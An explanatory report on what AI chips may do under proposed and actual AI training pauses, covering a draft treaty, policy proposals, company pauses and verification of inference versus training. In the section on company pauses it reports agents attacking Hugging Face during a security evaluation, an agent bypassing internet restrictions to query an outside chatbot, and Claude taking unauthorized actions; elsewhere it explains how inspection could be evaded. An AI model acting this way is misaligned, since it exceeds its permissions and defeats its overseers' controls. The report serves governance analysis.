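# Permitted uses of AI chips in monitored facilities during a training pause

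## What a training pause would do with existing AI chips

A training pause is an agreed halt, lasting months or decades, to training new and more capable AI models. Existing models can stay in use. Most detailed proposals rely on controlling hardware, because training a leading model takes thousands of specialised chips running for months, and officials can find a hall full of chips more easily than a piece of code. Many millions of these chips already exist, so anyone drafting a pause has to decide what happens to them.

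*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) is a draft treaty that covers what to do with existing AI chips during a training pause. It has fifteen articles with commentary, is written for a coalition led by the United States and China, and has no official standing. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues belong to the Technical Governance Team of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian organisation that expects AI far beyond human ability to be catastrophic if companies build it with present methods.

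### What an AI chip does

An AI chip is a processor built to multiply large grids of numbers. A language model consists mostly of such grids, which hold its weights, the billions or trillions of numbers used to turn a prompt into an answer. Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* lists Nvidia's Hopper and Blackwell GPUs, Google's TPU and Amazon's Trainium as prominent chip families.

Engineers count this arithmetic in FLOP, or floating-point operations. One FLOP is a single addition or multiplication. The size of a job is its total FLOP; the speed of a chip is its FLOP per second. Nvidia's H100, the standard AI chip of 2023 and 2024, peaks at 989 trillion FLOP per second when it works with 16-bit numbers, which comes to about 8.5 × 10^19 FLOP in a day. Real jobs never reach the peak, and Scher and colleagues treat half of it as realistic but optimistic. The total for any job is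 then:

total FLOP = number of chips × peak speed × share of peak achieved × running time

Because chips differ in speed, analysts convert mixed stocks of them into H100-equivalents. Scher and colleagues base the conversion on 16-bit speed. *AI Chip Sales*, a public database from the research organisation Epoch AI, uses 8-bit speed, which makes a Google TPU v7 equivalent to about 2.3 H100s. Epoch AI expects the choice to matter little in most cases, because a chip's peak speed usually doubles when the numbers it processes have half as many bits. Estimates made with the two methods are therefore roughly comparable.

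Neither version accounts for memory or the speed of connections between chips. Epoch AI modelled how many requests a chip can serve at once when an AI agent works with a very long text. One Nvidia GB300 matched eight H200s on that measure, although its lead in peak 8-bit speed is far smaller. The Russian technology site iXBT reported the result in *Совокупная мощность ИИ-чипов выросла за год в 4,6 раза* (2026). It also reported a check on a real model, Kimi K3, in which the GB300 delivered about half the modelled throughput. Counting only operations per second in a treaty will therefore give a wrong estimate of how many requests a hall of new chips can serve.

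### Three jobs on the same machine

Pre-training builds a model from random starting weights. The chips run text through the model, compare its prediction of each next token (a word or piece of a word) with the actual token, and adjust every weight to reduce the error. They repeat this over trillions of tokens. Post-training adjusts the resulting model using worked examples or reinforcement learning. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts a task, a program or another model scores the attempts, and the chips adjust the weights to make better attempts more likely. Inference is ordinary use of the model, in which the chips compute an answer without changing the weights.

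Inference and training, including reinforcement learning, rely on the same matrix multiplications. By the usual rule of thumb, inference takes about two FLOP per weight for each token. Training takes about six, because the chip must also work backwards through the model to find how much each weight contributed to the error, which uses the same kind of arithmetic. Reinforcement learning is even harder to distinguish from inference, since the attempts it learns from (its rollouts) are generated by the same computation that serves a paying customer. Number formats don't separate the two either, as Epoch AI understands that 8-bit arithmetic is now widely used for inference and also for training at the major laboratories.

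An inspector who counts 10,000 H100s in a building learns how much computing the building can do, but not which job the chips are running. Different jobs leave different physical traces, such as differences in power draw and in traffic between chips. An inspector has to measure these while the machines are working.

### How many chips there are

Epoch AI estimates that about 20 million H100-equivalents had been sold by the end of 2025 and that about 16 million of them were running, assuming a chip takes three months to go from sale to service. No comparable total for late 2026 has appeared. Epoch AI's *AI chips*, a data collection last updated in November 2026, reports that total computing capacity grew 2.6-fold in a year. If sales grew at that rate from the end of 2025, the total sold would reach about 50 million H100-equivalents by December 2026. This projection rests on rough estimates,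 since Epoch AI's ranges for chip sales mostly span a factor of two.

Concentrated ownership would make the chips easier to find. By Epoch AI's count, Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle held 71 per cent of the capacity at the end of 2025. The United States has received 72 per cent of the capacity sold since 2022, and China about 10 per cent. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* puts China's total at roughly 2.8 million H100-equivalents, including chips that Chinese firms rent abroad. Two separate calculations gave roughly that figure, but the paper gives the estimate as reliable only to within an order of magnitude.

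Training a frontier model takes a small share of the world's AI computing capacity. William Fithian, a statistician at Berkeley, told the magazine Nautilus that OpenAI probably trained GPT-6 Astra on more than 100,000 chips over four to six months. If it used 100,000 chips, each as powerful as three H100s, the run would have taken about 2 per cent of the capacity operating at the end of 2025. Fithian finds the number of chips reassuring because 100,000 would be hard to divert unnoticed. But inspectors could account for 90 per cent of the world's chips and still miss enough for several such runs.

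### Destroy, seal or supervise

Governments could destroy an existing AI chip, switch it off and seal it, or let it run under rules.

Destroying the chips would give the longest breakout time, the arms-control term for how long a state would need to reach a forbidden goal after dropping its commitments. Scher and colleagues estimate that if governments dismantled both the chips and the industry that makes them, a country might need a decade or more to build the hardware again. Destroying only the chips would give a much shorter delay. With a stock that grows 2.6-fold in a year, more than 60 per cent of the total is less than a year old, so factories left running at that year's average rate would replace everything scrapped in under two years. Destruction would also end every service that runs on the chips, including harmless ones, and nobody could reverse the decision if the danger passed.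 It does badly on all three things that Barnett, Scher and Abecassis (2025), in *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities*, say a halt must take into account besides risk: political viability, the benefits of existing AI, and reversibility.

Barnett and colleagues also describe the reverse policy, a moratorium on making new chips that might leave existing ones alone. Rival states could easily check that a chip factory is shut, and the paper's authors think control over existing chips would be useful but perhaps not necessary. Leaving those chips alone works only if the hardware for dangerous AI does not exist yet. They made this argument in 2025, and it gets weaker as more chips ship.

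Sealing the chips is the easiest option to verify. Inspectors only have to confirm that the machines are off and stay off, and the International Atomic Energy Agency already does similar work with more than 23,000 seals on equipment and material at nuclear sites. Owners keep their property, and governments can undo the measure in a day. This reversibility is also a weakness, because a state that breaks the seals regains its whole stock at once. Sealing gives up the use of the chips, as destruction does, but doesn't provide the long breakout time that destruction would.

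Supervised running lets existing services continue. It also gives a hesitant country a reason to sign, because members can keep using AI chips while outsiders lose access to new ones. But it leaves breakout time as short as sealing does, and it adds a risk that the other two options avoid, that a facility claiming to run inference could secretly train a model. Scher and colleagues acknowledge the objection about breakout time but still choose supervision. They judge that tracking chips and verifying their use is feasible, so a longer breakout time does not clearly justify shutting everything off.

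The whole design depends on that judgement, but only some of the technology behind it is ready. Barnett and colleagues rate data-centre controls, such as kill switches and limits on connections between chips, as ready to use, but say that monitoring built into the chips themselves lacks even working prototypes. Under the draft treaty, if the coalition's technical body cannot verify what a set of chips is doing, the operator must power them off and inspectors must confirm that they stay off. Owners who want to retire chips may also destroy them, provided that officials watch.

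### The 16-chip line and the 120-day deadline

Inspectors need to know where the chips are to supervise them. Article V of the draft therefore requires each country to bring every cluster above a certain size into a declared facility within 120 days of the treaty taking effect.

A cluster is "large enough" if it exceeds 16 H100-equivalents in either computing speed or memory. The memory limit (1,280 gigabytes) is meant to stop people from spreading a forbidden training run over many small sets of chips. Chips count as one cluster if they share a site, if the links between their servers add up to more than 25 gigabits per second, or if they work together on a job. Three ordinary eight-chip H100 servers in the same building exceed the threshold, as does a single 72-chip Nvidia GB200 system.

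Sixteen H100s cost around $500,000 in 2025. MIRI's *Summary* of the draft, from May 2026, compares the limit to the cluster of a well-funded university laboratory. Hobbyists' hardware falls well below it, and 16 chips are too slow to make a prohibited training run practical. Detection favors a higher limit, because smaller sites are harder to find. Scher and colleagues consider a site with 100,000 chips easy to find and one with 10,000 probably easy too. They are unsure about 1,000 and expect sites with fewer than 100 to be hard to find. They chose 16 despite this, and say the number may have to drop to eight.

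Most of the world's capacity would not have to move during consolidation. Owners of large data centres would keep their buildings and chips, subject to continuous monitoring. Smaller clusters may have to move to a bigger site, where their owners would use them remotely, much as cloud customers do. Each country would file a register of its clusters, listing chip types, quantities, interconnections and any available serial numbers, and renew it at least every 90 days. Any transfer would need 14 days' notice and approval. A broken chip would count as working until officials certified its destruction, so that working chips could not be hidden by reporting them as scrap.

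The deadline looks achievable for the big sites, which intelligence agencies probably already know about, but doubtful for the rest. Scher and colleagues note that declared facilities may need new halls before they can take in the smaller clusters. They mention a staged version that starts with sites above 100,000 H100-equivalents in the first ten days and then moves to smaller ones, though this would give a cheating state more time to hide things. If chips could report their own use from any location, they would not need to be moved. Scher and colleagues estimate that developing this capability would take two to five years, plus the time to build or retrofit the hardware.

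### Where the politics stands

As of December 2026, no government has signed an agreement to pause training. The pauses of 2026 were partial ones that companies imposed on their own training and can lift at any time. In September, the chief executives of Anthropic and OpenAI called for regulation to "pace the frontier", meaning slow the training of new models until safety measures catch up. Nautilus later reported that the American and Chinese governments had so far refused to slow AI through regulation.

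In October, more than two dozen researchers from Berkeley, Stanford, Oxford and elsewhere proposed a ten-year pause that would replace today's chips with ones unable to train models efficiently. The existing chips would need supervision until the new ones arrived. Wesley Holliday, a Berkeley philosopher who co-wrote the proposal, told Nautilus that political willingness might be the hardest part, and that worse cyberattacks could change it quickly. MIRI also concedes that political will is lacking. It sketches a slower route in which the United States and China begin with domestic chip tracking and limited exchanges of information, then negotiate binding limits later.

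Whether these plans should allow supervised use of AI chips depends partly on whether inspectors can tell permitted work from prohibited work when both use the same chips in the same building. Even if they can, the plans must also account for how quickly frontier training could resume when a pause ends or collapses. Permitted work will earn money, keep engineers employed and keep the machines in order, which may let the industry restart much faster.

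## Which uses proposals and actual pauses allow

Most plans for slowing AI would let people keep using existing models. They differ on what other work AI chips may do, and on what should happen when an inspector can't tell what a chip is doing. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues has the most detailed rules. Two American proposals followed in August 2026, after more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier*, an open letter asking the US government to develop ways of slowing automated AI research. *How to pace the US frontier* offers four options, from a complete stop on new training to a ceiling on risk. It comes from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group that also wrote *AI 2040*, a plan for an international slowdown. The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, proposed a lighter approach in *How Should the US Prepare for Increasingly Automated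 AI R&D?* (Fist, Khan and colleagues, 2026). OpenAI and Anthropic, meanwhile, paused parts of their own work.

| Rule or pause | Running existing models | Small training runs | Non-AI work | When nobody can verify the use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scher and colleagues: draft treaty | Yes, in monitored facilities | Yes; medium-sized runs need approval | Yes, in monitored facilities | Chips go off |
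| AI Futures Project: inference only | Yes, for outside customers | No | No, on the company's own chips | Auditors check; a treaty version might switch most chips off |
| AI Futures Project: fixed shares | At least 70% of computing | Yes, within the 5% left over or as published safety research | Only within the 5% left over | Auditors check |
| AI Futures Project: older models only | Yes, but recent models may not help with AI research | Yes | Yes | Auditors judge what counts as AI research |
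| AI Futures Project: risk ceiling | Yes, below the ceiling | Yes, below the ceiling | Not a target | Independent assessors estimate the risk |
| Fist and colleagues: incentives | Encouraged | Yes, with incentives against the riskiest research | Not a target | Better verification technology comes first |
| OpenAI, August 2026 | Outside the pause | Yes, except the paused reinforcement learning | Outside the pause | Company decides |
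| OpenAI, September 2026 | Not with tools, for the most capable models | Not for the most capable models, on the usual reading | Outside the pause | Company decides |
| Anthropic, summer 2026 | Yes, except some security tests | Yes, except higher-risk reinforcement learning | Outside the pause | Company decides |
| Anthropic, November 2026 | Outside the pause | Yes | Outside the pause | Company decides |

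### What may keep running under the draft treaty

Under the draft treaty, a data centre may run existing models, including current versions of ChatGPT, and may use its AI chips for non-AI work. The treaty restricts making new models, which includes any process that adjusts a model's weights through learning or search, such as pre-training, fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. Small training runs need no permission, medium ones need approval, and the largest are illegal (the limits range from 10^22 to 10^24 FLOP).

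To get approval for a medium run, the developer must give the coalition's technical body its training code, supervised access to all its data and an estimate of the total FLOP. Inspectors at the facility representing the United States and China must agree in writing before the run starts, and either side can refuse or ask for changes. The technical body can request copies of the partly trained model and halt the run if the model shows worrying abilities.

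A permitted job can still involve illegal research. A separate article of the draft treaty restricts research into better general-purpose models, training methods that work outside monitored facilities, and more efficient AI chips. Scher and colleagues want the restrictions to cover better algorithms for inference too. An operator could therefore serve an old model to millions of customers, but a team that found a way to get much more capable answers from the same weights might break the treaty without training anything. A run too small to need approval could also be illegal if it tested a restricted idea. Chip readings are unlikely to reveal an experiment's purpose, so the draft relies on interviews, whistleblowers and records of where researchers work. Research on particular applications, such as drug discovery or climate modelling, stays legal.

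Medicine, self-driving vehicles and safety evaluations can get exemptions. The technical body may presume approval for medium-sized training runs in such projects, or let the projects exceed even the upper training limit under its supervision. Its director-general can add other activities to the list after judging them safe. Any member of the Executive Council can veto an exemption, and the council starts with two members, the United States and China.

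The draft contains little on how to separate a medical model from a general model with medical knowledge. The closest thing to a test is in the research article, which protects application work that "does not advance general cognitive capabilities". A model that only reads X-rays would pass easily, but a large language model trained to advise doctors might not, because much of what makes it useful in a clinic would be useful elsewhere. Developers would have a strong reason to describe general models as medical ones, and the technical body would have to settle each case.

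### Switching off what nobody can verify

The technical body can try milder measures before applying the draft treaty's power-off rule to chips it can't verify. It can slow the links between chips, cap the chips' speed or restrict the number formats they use, making some forbidden jobs impractical and the remaining work easier to check.

The argument that supervision can work depends heavily on the rule. In *How to Catch a GPU*, Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) compared eight proposals for verifying or enforcing international AI agreements. They concluded that inspectors could prevent known chips from being used to break the rules even if dangerous training came to need much less computing, partly because an operator can cut the power to a whole facility from one point when monitoring leaves doubt. They describe better monitoring mainly as a way to make shutdown unnecessary, which would lower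 costs and make governments more willing to join. Their analysis covers only technical feasibility and leaves out legal, commercial and sovereignty problems, all of which would arise if a government were ordered to turn off a large part of its computing industry.

The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues is the only one of the eight proposals that would consolidate chips into monitored facilities. Seven of the eight include on-site inspectors, but only four require an authority to approve training in advance. Four proposals limit the total FLOP of a training run, and the highest threshold for a ban is 1,000 times the lowest. Two also cap computing speed, one at the equivalent of roughly 10,000 H100s and the other at roughly 100,000. A speed cap can apply to a large machine that only runs existing models, which a limit on training FLOP does not cover.

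The draft treaty weakens enforcement of its power-off rule by letting each member of the Executive Council veto the technical body's decisions. Read literally, this provision would let the United States or China block an order to switch off its own chips. The other country would still have its own intelligence and the treaty's enforcement measures, but a failed inspection would no longer automatically lead to a shutdown.

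The draft treaty lets sensitive sites, such as military and intelligence data centres, use more automated checks and admit foreign inspectors less often. Scher and colleagues think this would make the treaty easier to accept, but they concede that it could also damage the treaty if members saw the unequal treatment as unfair. Inspectors would also have the least access to these sites, where a state could plausibly hide covert training.

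### Rationing a company's computing

The AI Futures Project proposes regulating how a company divides its computing among different uses, without requiring approval for individual jobs. Under its emergency option, companies would run only inference for outside customers and leave any remaining chips idle. Customers would keep their services and the companies would keep earning revenue, but a company's own researchers could not use even existing models on its machines. The draft treaty does not distinguish between customers and staff in this way.

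The main attraction of this rule is its simplicity. The AI Futures Project thinks the US government could impose it with little setup time, as a stopgap until a regime that allows some training is ready. Safety research on company chips would stop too, because auditors would struggle to separate it from work on making models more capable. Under the plan, companies would also agree not to buy AI-generated data from outsiders or train on data kept from customers' use. Without those promises, a company could have an outside firm generate training material and send it back. Some progress would continue as engineers found cheaper ways to run the same models.

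Taken strictly, the rule would also stop an AI company from running a physics simulation on its own chips. But it applies only to frontier AI companies, so it would not affect a university or a weather service.

For a longer slowdown, the plan suggests reserving about 70 per cent of computing for customers and 25 per cent for safety research, which leaves 5 per cent for anything else, including training better models. Companies would publish the results of their safety research and nearly all of its code, with exceptions for details such as a model's architecture. Auditors would then not need to decide whether each experiment is really about safety, because a company that used its safety share to improve its products would be spending its own computing on improvements its competitors could use.

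However, researchers might avoid testing safety methods on the company's real production code, since publication would expose it. The AI Futures Project would therefore begin with a safety share of around 5 per cent, small enough to be tolerable if companies used it all for capabilities. Even in a well-run scheme, some safety research would advance capabilities. In its modelling, the group assumes that a 25 per cent safety share advances capabilities as much as another 5 per cent used for them directly, which doubles the effective research budget.

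Another option is to restrict which models companies can use for AI research. They could use a model for this research only if it had finished training some time earlier, perhaps nine months, but they could sell newer models to the public. The aim is to slow the loop in which AI systems speed up the development of their successors. Training runs of any size could continue, so this rule would slow progress without pausing training.

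The AI Futures Project would prefer to cap risk. Independent assessors with the same access as employees would estimate the danger from each company's planned work, and the company could do anything that stayed below the limit. The plan's illustrative limit is an average of about 1 per cent existential risk per company per month. Three companies running at that level for a year and a half would accumulate a risk of about 40 per cent. The project gives 40 per cent as an example of the level to which the United States might hold the risk alone while staying ahead of China, compared with 75 per cent at full speed. The draft treaty, by contrast, aims to permit only work that is far from dangerous.

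### Steering companies away from the riskiest research

The Institute for Progress is less sure that a slowdown is wise. In its summary of the report, it calls the term "pacing" vague and warns against taking any decision to slow AI lightly. It proposes that government first specify when automated AI research is likely to pose severe risks. Incentives would then push companies that crossed this threshold to move resources from the most dangerous research into making further automation safer or spreading the benefits of existing AI faster. Fist, Khan and colleagues also set out this proposal in *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*.

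The think tank would therefore have government promote running existing models, whereas the draft treaty only permits it. It wants any intervention to target only development that could cause serious and irreversible harm, which leaves scientific simulation unrestricted, and to avoid putting cautious companies at a disadvantage. Incentives are easier to introduce than bans and do less damage if the fears prove wrong. But they are weaker when they matter most, because a company that expects its riskiest research to win the market would need a very large payment to give it up.

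### What OpenAI and Anthropic stopped

The company pauses of 2026 were narrower than any treaty, and most responded to specific failures. In July, OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a security evaluation. On 18 August, OpenAI announced that it had paused deployment-focused reinforcement learning on its latest models for two weeks. The company's largest planned reinforcement learning run stayed on hold until 28 August, according to OpenAI's account, *Path to Astra* (2026).

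OpenAI went further in September, after an agent in a training run got around internet restrictions and queried an outside chatbot. It stopped that run and said it would pause "all other training, evaluation, and inference with tool-use (defined broadly)" for its most capable models, according to the Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026). Tool use means letting a model act, for example by running code or opening websites. The phrase "with tool-use" could apply only to inference or to everything in the list. If it applies to everything, a training run without tools could have continued. The press took the statement to mean that training of the latest models had stopped.

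OpenAI restricted an activity that the treaty drafters treat as comparatively safe, because the trouble came from what models did while they were running. A rule permitting all inference would not have addressed that. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that if a model capable of catastrophic harm through inference already exists, governments would have to control its use as well as further training, which would require more invasive measures.

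Anthropic's summer pause also targeted the activities that posed the danger. According to a company blog post reported in Axios's *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026), Anthropic paused outside security evaluations of unreleased models after three incidents it disclosed in July, and briefly stopped its in-house tests. For several weeks it also paused higher-risk reinforcement learning environments, the simulated settings in which a model practises tasks. Most reinforcement learning had resumed by the time of the post. Fortune (2026) reported that some in the industry credited the employees' open letter for both companies' pauses, while one prominent commentator hoped that next time companies would act before anything went wrong.

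On 30 November, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company would delay pre-training its next flagship model by at least six weeks, from November to January. According to UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026), he said that no incident had caused the delay and that the company wanted stronger safeguards first. Dozens of engineers moved from capabilities work to safety, monitoring and related teams, and more than 100 other employees were following.

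Smaller-scale research continued during the delay, and Amodei acknowledged that it would make up for some of the lost time. This is the largest difference from the draft treaty, which would forbid much of that research at any scale if it aimed at a more capable general model. Postponing one run by six weeks while smaller experiments continue mostly changes the schedule. The effect could be larger if security work fell behind and Anthropic extended the delay, as it has warned.

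Anthropic also adopted a short version of the older-models rule. For 14 days after training a model, it will not use that model for capabilities research, though safety and security work may go ahead. Amodei wants the law to require a similar wait of 60 to 90 days for significantly more powerful models. Both periods are far shorter than the nine months the AI Futures Project suggested.

The companies chose the scope of these pauses themselves. Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, argued that pacing means giving a laboratory enough time to meet reasonable safety standards, by choice or because it has to. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026), which quoted her, said there was no assurance that either company would take enough time without outside pressure.

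### Who has to prove what

Rules for AI chips can permit only listed uses or forbid only listed uses. The choice matters most for uses nobody thought of when writing the list. Under a list of permitted uses, the operator has to show that a new use belongs on it, whereas under a list of forbidden uses, the authorities have to show that the operator has broken a rule.

Scher and colleagues use both an approved list and a set of restricted categories. Medium training runs may use only techniques on the approved list, and any unauthorised training above the limits is presumed under the draft to be an attempt to build superintelligence. Chips must be switched off if their use is in doubt. Research is treated more leniently, as scientists may study anything outside the restricted categories. The approved list exists because a new technique could make a modest training run as powerful as a much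 larger one, which would defeat a limit based on FLOP. It also helps inspectors, since an unfamiliar method in a training run suggests that somebody has been doing restricted research. The drawback is that a harmless improvement, perhaps a better way to train a model to read scans, has to wait for the technical body to add it to the list.

*A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, an earlier version of the treaty from the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, was easier on developers. It allowed a medium run to go ahead if the international agency failed to respond within 30 days, though the agency could give notice that it needed longer. Member states could appeal against excessive delays. The later draft requires written approval from both the United States and China, so an overworked inspectorate would delay research that the earlier rule might have allowed.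 Exemptions in the earlier draft needed approval from two-thirds of a fifteen-member council, while in the later draft either country can block one alone.

The other plans divide the burden between companies and government differently. Under fixed shares, a company must show that enough of its computing serves customers and published safety research, but it need not explain how it uses the last 5 per cent. The Institute for Progress puts more of the burden on government, which must define a danger threshold before asking companies to change course. A risk ceiling requires companies to convince assessors that their work is safe enough. The AI Futures Project expects that companies would pressure the assessors, and worries that a government could use such subjective judgements to punish a company it disliked. Fixed shares are cruder, but they treat every company alike and make cheating easier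 to prove.

In their reply to Amodei, OpenAI leaders Sam Altman and Greg Brockman also put the burden of proof on developers, proposing that a company should prove it has protected against the risks of each new level of capability before moving up to it. UA.News noted that they explained neither the government's role nor what would happen to a company that broke the rules. Without a regulator to judge the proof, each company would decide for itself whether its protections were adequate.

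There is a good case for requiring operators to show that a disputed AI chip is being put to a permitted use. Training and inference use much of the same arithmetic, so inspectors will often be unsure which one a chip is running. Leaving doubtful chips on would reward cheaters for making their workloads hard to interpret, while switching them off would give every operator a reason to make its work easy to check and to help pay for better instruments. But switching them off would also harm people who have done nothing wrong. A hospital renting chips in a building that inspectors could not verify would lose its service along with everyone else there. How often that happened would depend on how well the inspectors' methods worked.

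## Running existing models, and when that still advances AI

A developer permitted to run existing models can use them to serve customers, but it can also save their answers and train another model on them, or use the answers to plan research that leads to a new model.

### One request through a serving cluster

Suppose a customer asks a model to summarise a contract. The operator has already copied the model's weights into the memory of several AI chips, since a large model rarely fits on one. Software breaks the contract into tokens and sends them to a group of chips with spare capacity.

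The chips first process all the prompt's tokens in parallel, which is possible because the whole prompt is available from the start. For each token they store some intermediate results, called the KV cache, to avoid computing them again. To generate the answer, the chips calculate a probability for every possible next token, software picks one, and the chips run the model again with that token added. A 500-token summary takes about 500 passes, one after another.

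A chip generating text spends most of its time reading memory. For a model with 70 billion 8-bit weights on a single H100, every pass reads 70 gigabytes from the chip's memory, which takes about 21 milliseconds at 3.35 terabytes per second. The arithmetic for one token would take about 0.07 milliseconds at the chip's peak 8-bit speed. Operators therefore process many customers' requests together, so that they all share each reading of the weights. The rollouts a model generates during reinforcement learning have the same bottleneck as most serving systems, according to *SortedRL* (2026), a paper on speeding up such training.

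When the answer is finished, the operator sends it to the customer and can clear the cache. The weights have not changed, so the model has learned nothing from the contract. The request and the answer may remain in the operator's logs.

### Who asks, and where the answers go

A developer's researchers can use the same model that serves its customers to find a bug in their training code or choose their next experiment. Most people think of serving customers when a rule permits inference, but these research uses involve the same computation and help develop the next model.

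A developer can have an existing model write thousands of worked solutions and later train a different model on them. It can also have the existing model generate rollouts for reinforcement learning. Or the model can run as an agent that does AI research for hours, writing code, launching experiments and reading the results.

These uses differ mainly in who sends the requests and what happens to the answers. Even a paying customer may be another AI developer.

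### Why reinforcement learning consists largely of inference

Gholipour, Assuncao and colleagues (2026), in *Rollout Efficiency in Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Large Language Models*, describe reinforcement learning as a loop. For a model that is learning mathematics, one round goes like this:

1. The developer selects a batch of problems, say 256.
2. The model attempts each problem several times. Sixteen attempts at each produce 4,096 rollouts.
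3. A program checks the answers, giving 1 to a correct attempt and 0 to a wrong one.
4. Training software compares each attempt with the others at the same problem.
5. The chips adjust the weights to make the better attempts more likely, and the developer copies the new weights to the machines that generate rollouts.

A common method makes the comparison in step 4 with this formula:

advantage = (score − average score for the problem) ÷ standard deviation of the scores

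If four of the sixteen attempts are correct, the average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43. Each correct attempt gets an advantage of about +1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6. If all sixteen are correct or all are wrong, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from that problem, even though the chips generated all sixteen attempts.

Only step 5 changes the weights. Step 2 is ordinary inference, often run on the same software that companies use to serve customers. The developer has to repeat step 2 every round because the updated model makes different attempts.

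Rollouts probably take about two-thirds of reinforcement learning's running time, judging by measurements published in 2026. Gholipour and colleagues measured 49 per cent on an ordinary workload and 58 per cent on one with longer reasoning. They also cite earlier measurements of about 70 per cent, 85 per cent and, for very long answers, over 90 per cent. *SRT* (2026) reports an average of 65 per cent across four training algorithms, on a small model. In *TAILROLL* (2026), where answers could run to 16,000 tokens, rollouts took 1,946 seconds of a 3,135-second step, or 62 per cent. A faster way of generating them cut the share to 53 per cent. A frontier developer's share could be higher because of long agent tasks, or lower because of better software.

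Rollouts make up a much smaller share when counted in FLOP. Generating a token takes two FLOP per weight and training on it takes six, so rollouts account for a quarter of the total if the developer trains once on every token. A treaty that limits a training run's total FLOP therefore has to specify whether rollouts count. The draft by Scher and colleagues counts reinforcement learning as training, which probably covers rollouts, but its definition doesn't mention them. A developer that didn't count rollouts could fit a third more training under the same limit, or more than four times as much if it trained on only one attempt in ten.

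### Rollouts in one building, training in another

Developers used to alternate between generating rollouts and updating the model, which left some chips idle at each stage. Recent systems increasingly do both at once on separate hardware, according to *ReFlow* (2026), and update the model using rollouts from slightly older versions of it. One system in the survey by Gholipour and colleagues generates rollouts on idle chips normally used to serve customers. Another sends out new weights faster by exploiting the fact that less than 2 per cent of them change in a step. Its developers report that transfers between clusters are almost 20 times faster.

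A data centre could therefore contribute most of the chip time for a reinforcement learning run without changing any weights on site. Its chips would load a model, receive prompts and produce tokens, as they do when serving customers. A rule that permits inference without further conditions would allow this. Inspectors would have to find the chips doing the updates, which might be in another building or another country.

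Rollouts leave some signs in the software and the request records. The survey lists several ways they differ from serving customers: the developer holds all the tasks at the start and sends them in batches, the same tasks come back in later rounds, and the weights keep changing. The software may also record the probability of each token, because the training software needs it. An inspector with access to these records could look for many answers to the same problem, followed by a new set of weights. A careful cheat could spread the requests out and mix them with customers' traffic, though this would slow the training.

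### What a file of saved answers is worth

The developer may not need to connect the two sites at all. In *Reinforcement Learning Can Be Recovered From Its Own Rollouts*, Sheng, Gu and colleagues (2026) trained a model of 1.7 billion weights with reinforcement learning for 1,000 steps and saved every rollout. They then returned to the starting model and trained it to imitate the saved answers in their original order, with one update for each batch, without telling it which answers were correct. Its scores closely followed the original run's, with average gaps of 0.2 to 1.1 percentage points on four tests of mathematics, science and logic.

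On a set of logic puzzles, the starting model trailed the finished one by 71.9 points. Training it repeatedly on the final batch alone, 0.1 per cent of the rollouts, cut the gap to 0.9 points. A smaller model needed the last 50 batches to come equally close on school mathematics. Sheng and colleagues conclude that much of the computing in reinforcement learning goes into finding better answers, and that a model can learn from those answers with little computing once they exist. They also found that one model's rollouts can train another.

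In the mathematics experiment, the last batch held 4,096 answers. If each were 4,000 tokens long, the batch would be about 65 megabytes of text, small enough to carry out of the building on a memory stick. Training the 1.7-billion-weight model on that text 100 times would take about 1.7 × 10^19 FLOP, or nine hours on one H100 running at half its peak speed. Inspectors could not realistically notice such a small training run. However, Sheng and colleagues only tested models of up to 4 billion weights, and a frontier model might need far more answers.

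Training a model to imitate saved answers can only recover the abilities of the model that wrote them. A model has nothing to learn from imitating its own unsorted output, because it already produces such answers. In another test, the researchers replayed the batches in reverse order. The model's score on a mathematics test rose from about 57 to 70 per cent while learning from late rollouts, then fell back to about 57 per cent as it reached the early ones.

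To improve on an approved model, a developer has to add information, for instance by scoring the model's answers and keeping only the best. It could collect these answers throughout a pause and train on them afterwards. The AI Futures Project considers such stockpiling one of the main weaknesses of allowing only inference for customers. Stockpiling is less useful than full reinforcement learning, though, because all the answers come from the same fixed model. Reinforcement learning updates the weights between rounds, which is why later rounds improve on earlier ones.

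### Existing models as AI researchers

A model can also speed up AI development without producing training data, by doing some of the researchers' work. In September 2026, Anthropic reported in a post on measuring the pace of AI development that its model Claude had "led" 26 per cent of the company's AI research and development in August, under human supervision, up from below 1 per cent in February. Anthropic used its own models to make these ratings, so the rise is not independent evidence.

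The same month, OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration* (2026) that it had built an "automated research intern". It defines this as a system that, under human direction, can carry out well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. This claim also rests on the company's own measurements, and people still set OpenAI's research priorities. Help Net Security pointed out in *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026) that people had to step in during more than half of the successful agent tasks lasting four to eight hours.

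An outside test was less favorable. Kirgis and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, gave agents running Claude Opus 4.8 the research questions from two unpublished papers. The agents did all the engineering, but the papers' original authors rejected both results. Two papers are a small sample, and Anthropic has since released stronger models, but the outcome fits OpenAI's description of an intern that needs direction.

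The speedup from using a model can differ from the share of the work it leads. If Claude did its 26 per cent instantly and everything else took as long as before, the whole would finish about 1.35 times as fast. Help with the remaining work would increase that speedup, and time spent correcting the model's mistakes would reduce it. A pause would limit what research agents could do, since many AI experiments involve training a model. But agents could still look for better prompts, faster inference software or more efficient training methods to use later.

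Scher and colleagues based their draft on the view that, as of August 2025, existing models did not obviously seem capable enough for their use to bring superintelligence much closer. They concede that inference, as well as training, would need controls once a model could substantially automate AI development or cause a catastrophe merely by being run. They worry that automated research would find more efficient algorithms, which could make up for the limits on hardware. By the trend they cite, the computing needed to reach a given level of ability falls to a third each year. After two years, a training run at the treaty's ceiling would achieve as much as a run with nine times the computing would have at the start. If AI agents made two years of such progress each year, the multiple would be 81.

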